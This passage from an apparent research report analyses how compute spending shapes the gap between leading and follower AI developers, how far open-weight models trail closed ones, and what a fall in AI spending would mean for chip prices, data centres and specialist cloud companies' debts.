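| 12 | almost 100% | 99% | 150,000 hours | 250 hours |

By year 12, the two models are almost equally good at one-hour tasks, but the leader's model can handle tasks 600 times as long. The figures for later years illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

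Errors on individual steps explain both results. Suppose the leader's model gets one step in 1,000 wrong and the follower's gets one in 100 wrong. The leader's model completes a ten-step task 99% of the time, and the follower's 90%. If both then make a tenth as many errors, the success rates become 99.9% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to one. But the length of task each model can complete half the time grows from 690 steps to 6,900 for the leader and from 69 to 690 for the follower, so the difference in length becomes ten times larger.

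A programmer who checks an AI's work every hour cares about the success rate on short tasks and will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will keep preferring it. Similarly, the strongest chess programs can keep improving, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is all most players need.

Language models may be close to good enough for some programming. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites many reports that recent open-weight models work as useful coding agents on modest home computers and come close to the best closed models of late 2025.

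A slowdown in spending lets the gap close on more measures. Once the leader stops raising its budget, its effective compute stays a constant multiple of the follower's instead of pulling further away. By the same reasoning as before, the gap then closes on any smooth measure that grows more slowly than log C. This condition is much easier to meet than growing more slowly than log log C.

In the boundary case, where a measure grows exactly like log C, the gap stays the same. General ability could be one such measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and models scores on it as rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On that scale, a slowdown would stop the leader's advantage from growing but would not reduce it.

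Task length grows faster than log C, and Whitfill and colleagues model it as a power of compute. If the leader in the METR example stopped raising its budget after five years, it could handle tasks about 15 times as long as the follower could, and that ratio would stay constant. The difference in hours would keep growing, from about 35 in year five to about 900 in year ten.

A ceiling also weakens the case for spending more. Fogelson and colleagues note that a large investment brings only a temporary advantage on measures with a ceiling, so the return depends on how much customers will pay for abilities without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. It warns that developers may sharply reduce this spending if it brings in too little revenue. If most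 paid work turned out to have a ceiling, leading developers might slow down because their customers no longer needed better models.

### Prizes that go only to the best

A tiny advantage can be worth a lot when only the winner gets paid. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where one side has to lose. In such cases the leader can keep winning even as its performance advantage shrinks towards zero.

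Chance makes the outcome less one-sided. On the standard rating scale for head-to-head comparisons, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins 53%. If each customer tried both models once and chose the better answer, those percentages would also be the leader's share of customers. If one customer with a very large contract tested both models thousands of times, the leader would almost certainly win the whole contract with either lead. Small developers therefore have a better chance in markets with many buyers who each judge for themselves.

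*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers invest to raise their win rate. In this model, a follower catches up if extra investment still helps it most where it is furthest behind. It may not catch up if investment stops helping while the gap is still large, which might happen if it lacked the data or skills to improve in some field.

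Ratings from LM Arena, a public leaderboard, fit the more hopeful case. For every ten points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model tended to improve by an additional 4.8 points. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. But these developers were also raising their budgets, so their progress does not show that a developer with a fixed budget can catch up. Raman and colleagues also caution that their data cannot show that competition caused the gap to narrow.

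Leaders could lose this kind of advantage if they shared their methods. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, the contest for the prize disappears if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, because none can get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

### Secret methods

The meek-models calculation assumes that every developer has the same algorithms. If the leader had a secret method that made its compute ten times as effective, the follower's lag would grow by about 1.7 years, just as it would if the leader's budget were ten times larger. If the leader's secret methods improved faster than the shared ones, the lag would keep growing even after the leader stopped raising its budget. On a measure with a ceiling, the follower would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress reached everyone.

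In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such advantages in 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train it. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

A developer's own methods mattered more for smaller models. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest advantages, using compute about 60 times as effectively as small developers. In the meek-models calculation, an advantage that large is worth about three years. But even after adjusting for release date, some models were about 40 times as efficient as others from the same developer, so much of the difference may come from experimentation and choices about individual models rather than a lasting secret.

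The study provides little evidence about the secrets of today's frontier developers. Its estimates of the advantages held by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because the companies do not publish their training compute. It also left out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer is unlikely to stay at the frontier without access to rapidly growing compute, which is consistent with the lag in the meek-models calculation.

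Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Such a developer might invent better methods, but the leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. It might copy the leaders' methods, but they can copy its methods too, and training a new model with a copied method takes months. If an improvement helps both sides equally, the leaders still have ten times the compute.

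Training on the output of a stronger model is more promising because it mostly helps the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If it reduced the effective difference from tenfold to threefold, the lag in the meek-models calculation would fall from 1.7 years to 0.8. But this method can't take a follower far past the model it learns from, and the leaders could refuse to sell access to their best models.

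### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Some algorithms help large developers more even when nobody keeps them secret. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without various improvements. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the combined gain from all the improvements they tested or found in other research was less than 100-fold.

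Most of the remaining gains seem to come from improvements whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to about 10²² calculations, roughly the level for notable models in 2023, gives the transformer an advantage of several hundredfold. Together, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

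If this is right, 2.8-fold a year is too optimistic for a developer that trains only small models. At the smallest scales, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. A follower without enough compute would gain nothing from new algorithms until it could afford more.

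The evidence for this is limited because the experiments used tiny models, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the results to training runs many thousands of times larger. They also leave out most improvements in data and reasoning, which may help small models more. Fogelson and colleagues point out that gains of this kind would slow the follower but not stop it from catching up on measures that have a ceiling.

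A slowdown would make this advantage grow more slowly, because the leaders would no longer be moving to the larger scales where the algorithms work best. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparent past progress in algorithms would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. A slowdown would therefore slow the leaders' progress by more than their spending alone suggests. The follower would keep whatever gains its own scale allowed, but it would have fewer new discoveries to copy, since researchers may not recognise an algorithm that works well only at large scale until someone pays for a large test.

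## How fast do frontier capabilities reach cheaper and open models?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had three to seven months earlier. (Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models.) The cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling by more than 90% a year. If frontier progress slowed, open-weight developers could catch up. But they keep up partly by copying the leaders, so a slowdown could also leave them with less to copy.

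### Measuring the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

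How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. If developers released an open model that was two months behind and then no better one for four months, the lag would rise from two months to six and average four.

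Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January to late May 2026, and the average was four months. It compared scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by more than chance could explain. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. The margins of error overlap, so the two may count as equal under this rule. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

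The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. One likely reason is that closed models improved unusually fast in the spring. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models since 2023, describes two closed models from April 2026 as among the largest jumps it has seen.

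One of the two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called the first model able to build sophisticated hacking programs without human help. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Their finding is compatible with Barry's longer lag, because a model can gain a new ability before it matches how well the leader performed.

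The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But it put the average lag of open models at only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, probably partly because the open group included American models such as Meta's Llama.

### Is the lag shrinking?

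In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through the lags of earlier open models and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

The line had started from a high point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024, falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But V3 was an unusually bad case. DeepSeek's next model, R1, came out only a month later and was about four months behind on Raschka's index. His figures for five major releases show no steady trend:

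| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Other measures of the lag have moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four in 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but it compared open models with closed ones from before the April jump. The lag on general tests seems to have risen and fallen with each release while staying mostly between two and six months.

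A steady lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind on METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. Closed models double their time horizon every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. A year later, with the same lag and pace, the figures would be about 54 and 31 hours.

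Mozilla, which promotes open software, also estimates that open models double their time horizon faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The failure of Doubleword's forecast is a good reason not to count on that.

### Test scores and longer work

Open models may be further behind in real work than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests.

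Tests that developers have had less chance to prepare for give this some support. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on the general index. The test is small, though, with 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

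AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity problems and one long task, a complete attack on a simulated company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short problems, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems, and on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best closed model even when it was new.

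AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. Breaking into a network is an unusual job, but much ordinary work also requires many steps in a row, so a company that wants to hand over whole projects would probably find open models more than the usual three or four months behind.

### The falling cost of a given score

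In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The cost in that example fell much faster than average. It fell 750-fold in 18 months, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would have cut it only about 47-fold, to about six tenths of a cent. The starting price was probably high because the few models that could reach 75% at the time were new and expensive.

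Cheaper chips account for only a 1.3-fold fall in price each year. Better models, better software and lower profit margins must account for the remaining tenfold fall.

List prices fall more slowly than the cost of achieving a given benchmark score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, although individual prices vary widely. Even the faster rate is a fall of less than 50% a year, compared with 92% for a 13-fold annual decline. Today's cheap models are also much better than last year's, so a customer satisfied with last year's quality can save by switching to a cheaper type of model, as well as from falling prices within each type.

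Customers who always want the best model save much less. Prices for the most expensive models showed no steady decline, because developers charge extra for new abilities. Competition can remove that premium quickly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 in early 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since DeepSeek could not otherwise have sold a reasoning model so cheaply at a profit. DeepSeek may have made little or no profit, but customers still got the lower price.

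AISI found similar cost differences among newer models. On problems that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

A chip shortage could keep prices up even as efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

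### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Cheaper models could come from techniques that everyone has or from one company's private knowledge. In their study of 809 models from 2022 to early 2025, Mertens and colleagues separated the two from each other and from the effect of compute. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of data, then fitted one equation to the MMLU-Pro scores:

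log odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The log odds of a score y are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), a scale that keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it measures progress that developers share. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The model term captures whatever remains, such as special tuning of a single model.

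Dividing any of these terms by 0.789 gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. With the same compute and developer, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log odds than models from the first. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 7.5 (0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877, and 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5).

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain how the best score rose and how the size of the smallest model able to score at least 15% fell.

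| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) | Flan UL2 (16.6%) |
| Later model | GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| Change in training compute | about 5,000 times as much | one-fiftieth as much |
| Effect of compute on log odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
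| Effect of individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Compute accounted for 77% of the early leader's performance and 88% of the later leader's. For the small models, shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally and together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. The cut is almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included, but such a record can depend on one exceptional model.

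Some of the efficiency of small models may depend on large ones. Mertens and colleagues count help from a "teacher" model as part of a developer's technique, but their compute estimate covers only the model's own training. When a small model learns from a large one, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

The equation left 47% of the variation among the 809 models unexplained. The study relied on outside estimates of training compute for 16 models, but excluding them did not change the main result. Adding ten reasoning models to the analysis reduced the share of frontier progress attributed to compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The leading developers have since adopted reasoning, so compute may explain less of the frontier's progress in 2026 than it did in the study.

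### How techniques spread

Published research lets a follower use a method without paying for the failed experiments behind it. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release despite limited public information. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months and may have needed only a tenth of the training compute, but the figure for o1 is a guess.

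Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some did in leaving OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI. Leading developers, in turn, hire from smaller companies and universities. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion.

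Distillation transfers some abilities better than others, so a follower that relies on it can nearly match the leader on one test and be far behind on another. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 trained on R1's answers scored 92.8% on a standard mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%.

Open releases spread abilities most directly, because another developer can start from the finished model, as happened with Qwen.

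These channels probably help explain why the measured lags are so short. In the meek-models calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 1.7 years behind. Many open-weight developers have budgets about that size or smaller, yet the best of them are only months behind. Their budgets have also been growing, which the calculation does not account for.

### Who pays for open models?

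Open models have many users, but a user who downloads one may pay its developer nothing. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In July 2026, its five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking exaggerates these models' popularity, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

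Large companies can afford to give models away if this helps another part of their business. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls this commoditising a complement, which means making something cheap so that people buy more of what goes with it. Amazon, for example, can make money from Ergo by renting out the chips that run it.

Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax need revenue from their models, so some of their licences now place conditions on commercial use. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open. Smaller users can still run both models without an agreement. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

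Nonprofit and public money supports a few other projects. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Both have far smaller budgets than frontier developers.

The supply of open models depends on a few companies, which can change their policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open models were the way forward, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model and only later offered an open version. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after R1's success. Use is also concentrated. Lambert observes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that many more developers offer open models than closed ones, but that users choose only a few of them.

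Open-weight developers also have much less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Most of the strongest open models come from China, which has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States (Epoch AI).

### If the frontier slows

Followers would probably close much of the gap if the leaders trained new models more slowly but kept selling the ones they had. On Mozilla's figures, open models would need to handle tasks 1.74 times as long to match the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped improving and open models kept their present pace, that would take about three months. If the leaders instead took twice as long to double the length of tasks their models can handle, it would take about five months. Followers would probably slow down as they caught up, though,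 because they would have less to copy and would need to make more discoveries of their own.

The usual ways of measuring the lag would also no longer give the same result. Suppose an open model matched a closed one that was a year old but still the best available. Epoch AI's method would give a lag of zero, because no closed model was better. Raschka's would give a lag of a year, because a closed model first reached that level a year earlier.

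A slowdown in releases would be worse for followers than a slowdown in training. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. If leaders did this with all their best models, other developers could not distil those models and would learn less about which new abilities were possible. Published comparisons might then show open models catching up even as the leaders' private models pulled further ahead.

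A shortage of money could hurt followers even if it slowed the leaders. Meta and Amazon would have to fund open models from the same budgets as their data centres, and start-ups would find it harder to raise money. Some developers might keep their next models closed so that every user had to pay. Other developers could still build on the models already published, but they would have less compute and fewer new frontier models to learn from.

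## What would happen to AI chips and data centres if spending fell?

A fall in AI spending would probably leave plenty of cheap computing, but the chips would not last as long as the unused fibre that newcomers bought after the telecoms bust. Kshirsagar doubts newcomers would benefit at all. He argues that AI chips last only one to three years, so after a crash in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless". He probably underestimates how long chips last, but their price could still fall a long way.

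### Chips, buildings and power

Most of the money in an AI data centre goes into computing hardware, which ages faster than the rest of the site. On rough estimates, a five-gigawatt site would cost about $200 billion, of which $140 billion would pay for this hardware and the rest for buildings, power and cooling. Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over five or six years, heavy equipment over 10 to 13 and buildings over up to 40. A grid connection doesn't wear out in the same way, and it stays valuable as long as electricity is scarce.

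The buildings and power supply are therefore the closest equivalent to fibre. Their owner can replace the chips, as carriers replaced the equipment on old fibre, provided the site can cool the new ones. But chips are most of the cost, so a newcomer who got the $200 billion site for free, with chips too old to use, would still have to spend $140 billion on new ones. The time saved might matter more than the money, since the largest sites take years to build.

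### How long chips last

A company can halve the yearly depreciation charge for its servers by assuming that they will last twice as long (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers used to assume three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half.

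The investor Michael Burry estimates that these long useful lives will hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably choose different lives, and a company that chooses too long a life has to report the loss later. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. theCUBE Research expects the useful life of AI servers to settle at about five years.

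A slowdown would reduce reported profit margins even if six years were the right lifespan to assume for a chip. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that a chip earns most of its money early, while its owner records the same depreciation every year. He calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash that chips earn if the number installed grows by 50% a year. If the number stops growing, the average chip is older and depreciation rises to 40% of that cash.

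Accounting lives don't measure how long chips physically last. Using records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, Zeoli calculated that 0.36% of A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, and 0.82% of H100s needed replacing each year. Only six chips failed, so the rates are uncertain. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's A100s were also busy only about half the time. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older V100 chips at more than 80% of capacity for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a serious memory error.

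Other systems needed more repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, often so badly that the supplier had to fix it. The Titan supercomputer, also at Oak Ridge, ran for nearly seven years, but its 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues found in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) that the GPUs' reliability depended heavily on cooling. A chip can therefore last much longer than three years if someone pays for its upkeep, but a bankrupt owner might stop paying.

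Zeoli traces the claim that AI chips last one to three years to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully used. Google and Microsoft kept three older Nvidia chip models in their clouds until seven to nine years after launch.

### What old chips rent for

A chip that still works may not earn much. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collects the prices that cloud companies advertise for different generations of Nvidia chips.

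| Chip | Announced | Median advertised rent per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $0.99 |
| A100 | 2020 | $1.94 |
| H100 | 2022 | $3.92 |
| H200 | 2023 | $4.61 |
| B200 | 2024 | $7.99 |
| B300 | 2025 | $9.32 |

Large customers usually pay less because they negotiate contracts of six months or more. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Epoch AI gives a rise of 30% for GPU rental prices in general. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before.

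These prices show that a two-year-old chip can still be valuable, but they come from a shortage. Demand for AI coding tools and image generators had jumped. Memory had become so expensive that some cloud companies delayed buying new servers, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Customers who couldn't get new chips were therefore willing to pay a lot for old ones.

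In a glut, new chips would be idle too, and their owners would cut prices to attract customers. A milder version of this has already happened. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023, but the average short-term price had fallen to $3.60 by early 2025, as cloud companies with more spare chips competed hard on price even though demand was still growing. The oldest chips lost value even in the shortage, with the median advertised rent for those from before 2020 falling from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

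### The Colossus lease

Anthropic's lease of xAI's Colossus 1 is the best-known case of a company renting out an older data centre. Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and about 150,000 of its 220,000 chips are H100s. By the time of the deal in May 2026, xAI had reportedly moved its main training work to the newer Colossus 2, so Colossus 1 could have been partly idle without a tenant.

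We can't tell from the lease what the older chips are worth, because Anthropic is also renting part of Colossus 2. Anthropic was paying SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month in June and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in the expanded deal, according to Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026).

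Anthropic could pay SpaceX as much as $120.5 billion by 2029, but it can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, according to 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could return the capacity by the end of May 2027. SpaceX would then have to find another tenant in a much weaker market.

### When an old chip is worth running

Fortune (2026) describes a chip as economically obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, its running costs and the cost of the money invested in it. By that standard, many chips could become obsolete soon after a crash. But switching a chip off doesn't recover its purchase price, so the owner will keep it running as long as the rent covers the running costs, as will anyone who buys it later.

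Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.05 an hour in electricity and $0.36 in colocation, which means space, cooling and connections in someone else's data centre. If the chip is always rented out, a rent of $0.41 an hour covers these costs. If it is rented out only half the time, the owner still pays for colocation when it is idle, so the rent has to be about $0.77 an hour ($0.05 + $0.36 ÷ 0.5). A100s currently rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, so rents could fall by about a quarter or more before the income from a half-used chip no longer covered these costs.

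An owner with an empty building would accept less, because the space would otherwise earn nothing. But if electricity were scarce, the owner might earn more by removing the A100 and using its power for a newer chip.

Competition from new chips is a bigger threat. Suppose a new chip does six times as much work as an A100 and costs two and a half times as much to run, or $1.03 an hour. In a deep glut, its owner might rent it out for little more than that. To match that price for the same work, an A100's owner would have to charge about $0.17 an hour ($1.03 ÷ 6). That is less than half the A100's running cost, so the owner would switch it off.

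A chip's resale value falls faster than its rent. The table shows what an H100 with three years of use left would earn after running costs, using Zeoli's assumptions that it costs $0.40 an hour to run and is rented out 70% of the time. He puts its original cost at $40,000, including a share of the server and network.

| Rent per hour | Earnings over three years |
|---|---|
| $2.35 (March 2026 contract price) | $35,900 |
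| $1.70 (October 2025 contract price) | $23,900 |
| $0.80 | $7,400 |
| $0.50 | $1,800 |

Kshirsagar's phrase "comparatively worthless" would be about right if H100 rents fell by almost 80% from their March level. Rents fell by more than half between 2023 and early 2025 without a bust, so a fall of almost 80% is possible.

Low computing prices would help newcomers. Old chips would be useless to them only if renting new chips cost less than running old ones to do the same work, and in that case newcomers could rent the new chips. Either way, computing would be cheap for several years, until owners retired the surplus. Use of AI could spread even if the same companies still owned the chips, and established developers would pay the same low prices as newcomers.

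### The debts of specialist clouds

Specialist cloud companies would probably be the first owners to fail. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It paid $846 million in interest that quarter, four times its operating income. The company says it will not issue more unsecured debt (debt not backed by specific assets) at current interest rates through 2027. Instead, it plans to borrow against its customer contracts at roughly half the interest rate on its riskier bonds. It also expects about $9 billion in advance payments from customers over three months.

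CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than it generated from its operations (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If customers wanted less computing, CoreWeave would lose both future sales and advance payments it needs for construction.

Long contracts give chip owners and their lenders some protection. CoreWeave's customers have agreed to buy $132.5 billion of services, and in August it signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the design will be nine years old. SemiAnalysis explains that lenders often match the length of a loan to the customer's contract, so the loan should be repaid before the chips' owner has to find a new customer. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the computing to an AI developer, so the lender depends on the hyperscaler's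 credit instead of the developer's.

A contract still protects these companies only if the customer keeps paying, and they have few customers. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depends on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or comes with a right to cancel. A cloud company that leases its buildings must keep paying rent even if a customer leaves.

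Elon Musk expects most of the more than 200 specialist clouds to fail or merge. He says lenders have nearly stopped financing companies whose only large business is AI data centres. SpaceX competes with these companies, so Musk has an interest in saying this, but CoreWeave's high borrowing costs support his point about lenders.

### Who would buy?

A failed cloud company probably wouldn't sell its chips one by one. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that loan agreements at three specialist clouds, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Companies also rarely move installed servers. A buyer would more likely take over a whole site or company, or buy its debt at a discount.

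If a data-centre company went bankrupt, its lenders could become its owners, even if they didn't want to. Lenders know little about running data centres, so they would probably hire an operator or keep the existing managers. CoreWeave's interest payments equal 23% of its revenue, so if its lenders exchanged the debt for shares, the company could cut its prices by almost a quarter and be no worse off than before. Bankruptcy could therefore leave a stronger competitor to the hyperscalers, as long as no hyperscaler bought it.

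The hyperscalers could easily afford to buy failed companies, because a cut in spending would free much of the cash they now put into construction. CoreWeave's debt is less than a tenth of the five hyperscalers' combined annual operating cash flow. They might want a failed company's buildings and power connections more than its chips, because they would have idle chips of their own. Some would already know the sites, as Microsoft knows CoreWeave's. If they bought most of the failed companies, a bust would increase their share of the world's compute.

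Frontier developers could also buy data centres. With the $131 billion it had on hand, Anthropic could buy several sites the size of Colossus 1. That would spread ownership beyond the hyperscalers, though only to a company that already leads in models. A government could also buy a site and offer the capacity to universities and small companies, in line with Kshirsagar's proposal for public access to compute. Even at a quarter of its original cost, Colossus 1 would cost more than $3 billion.

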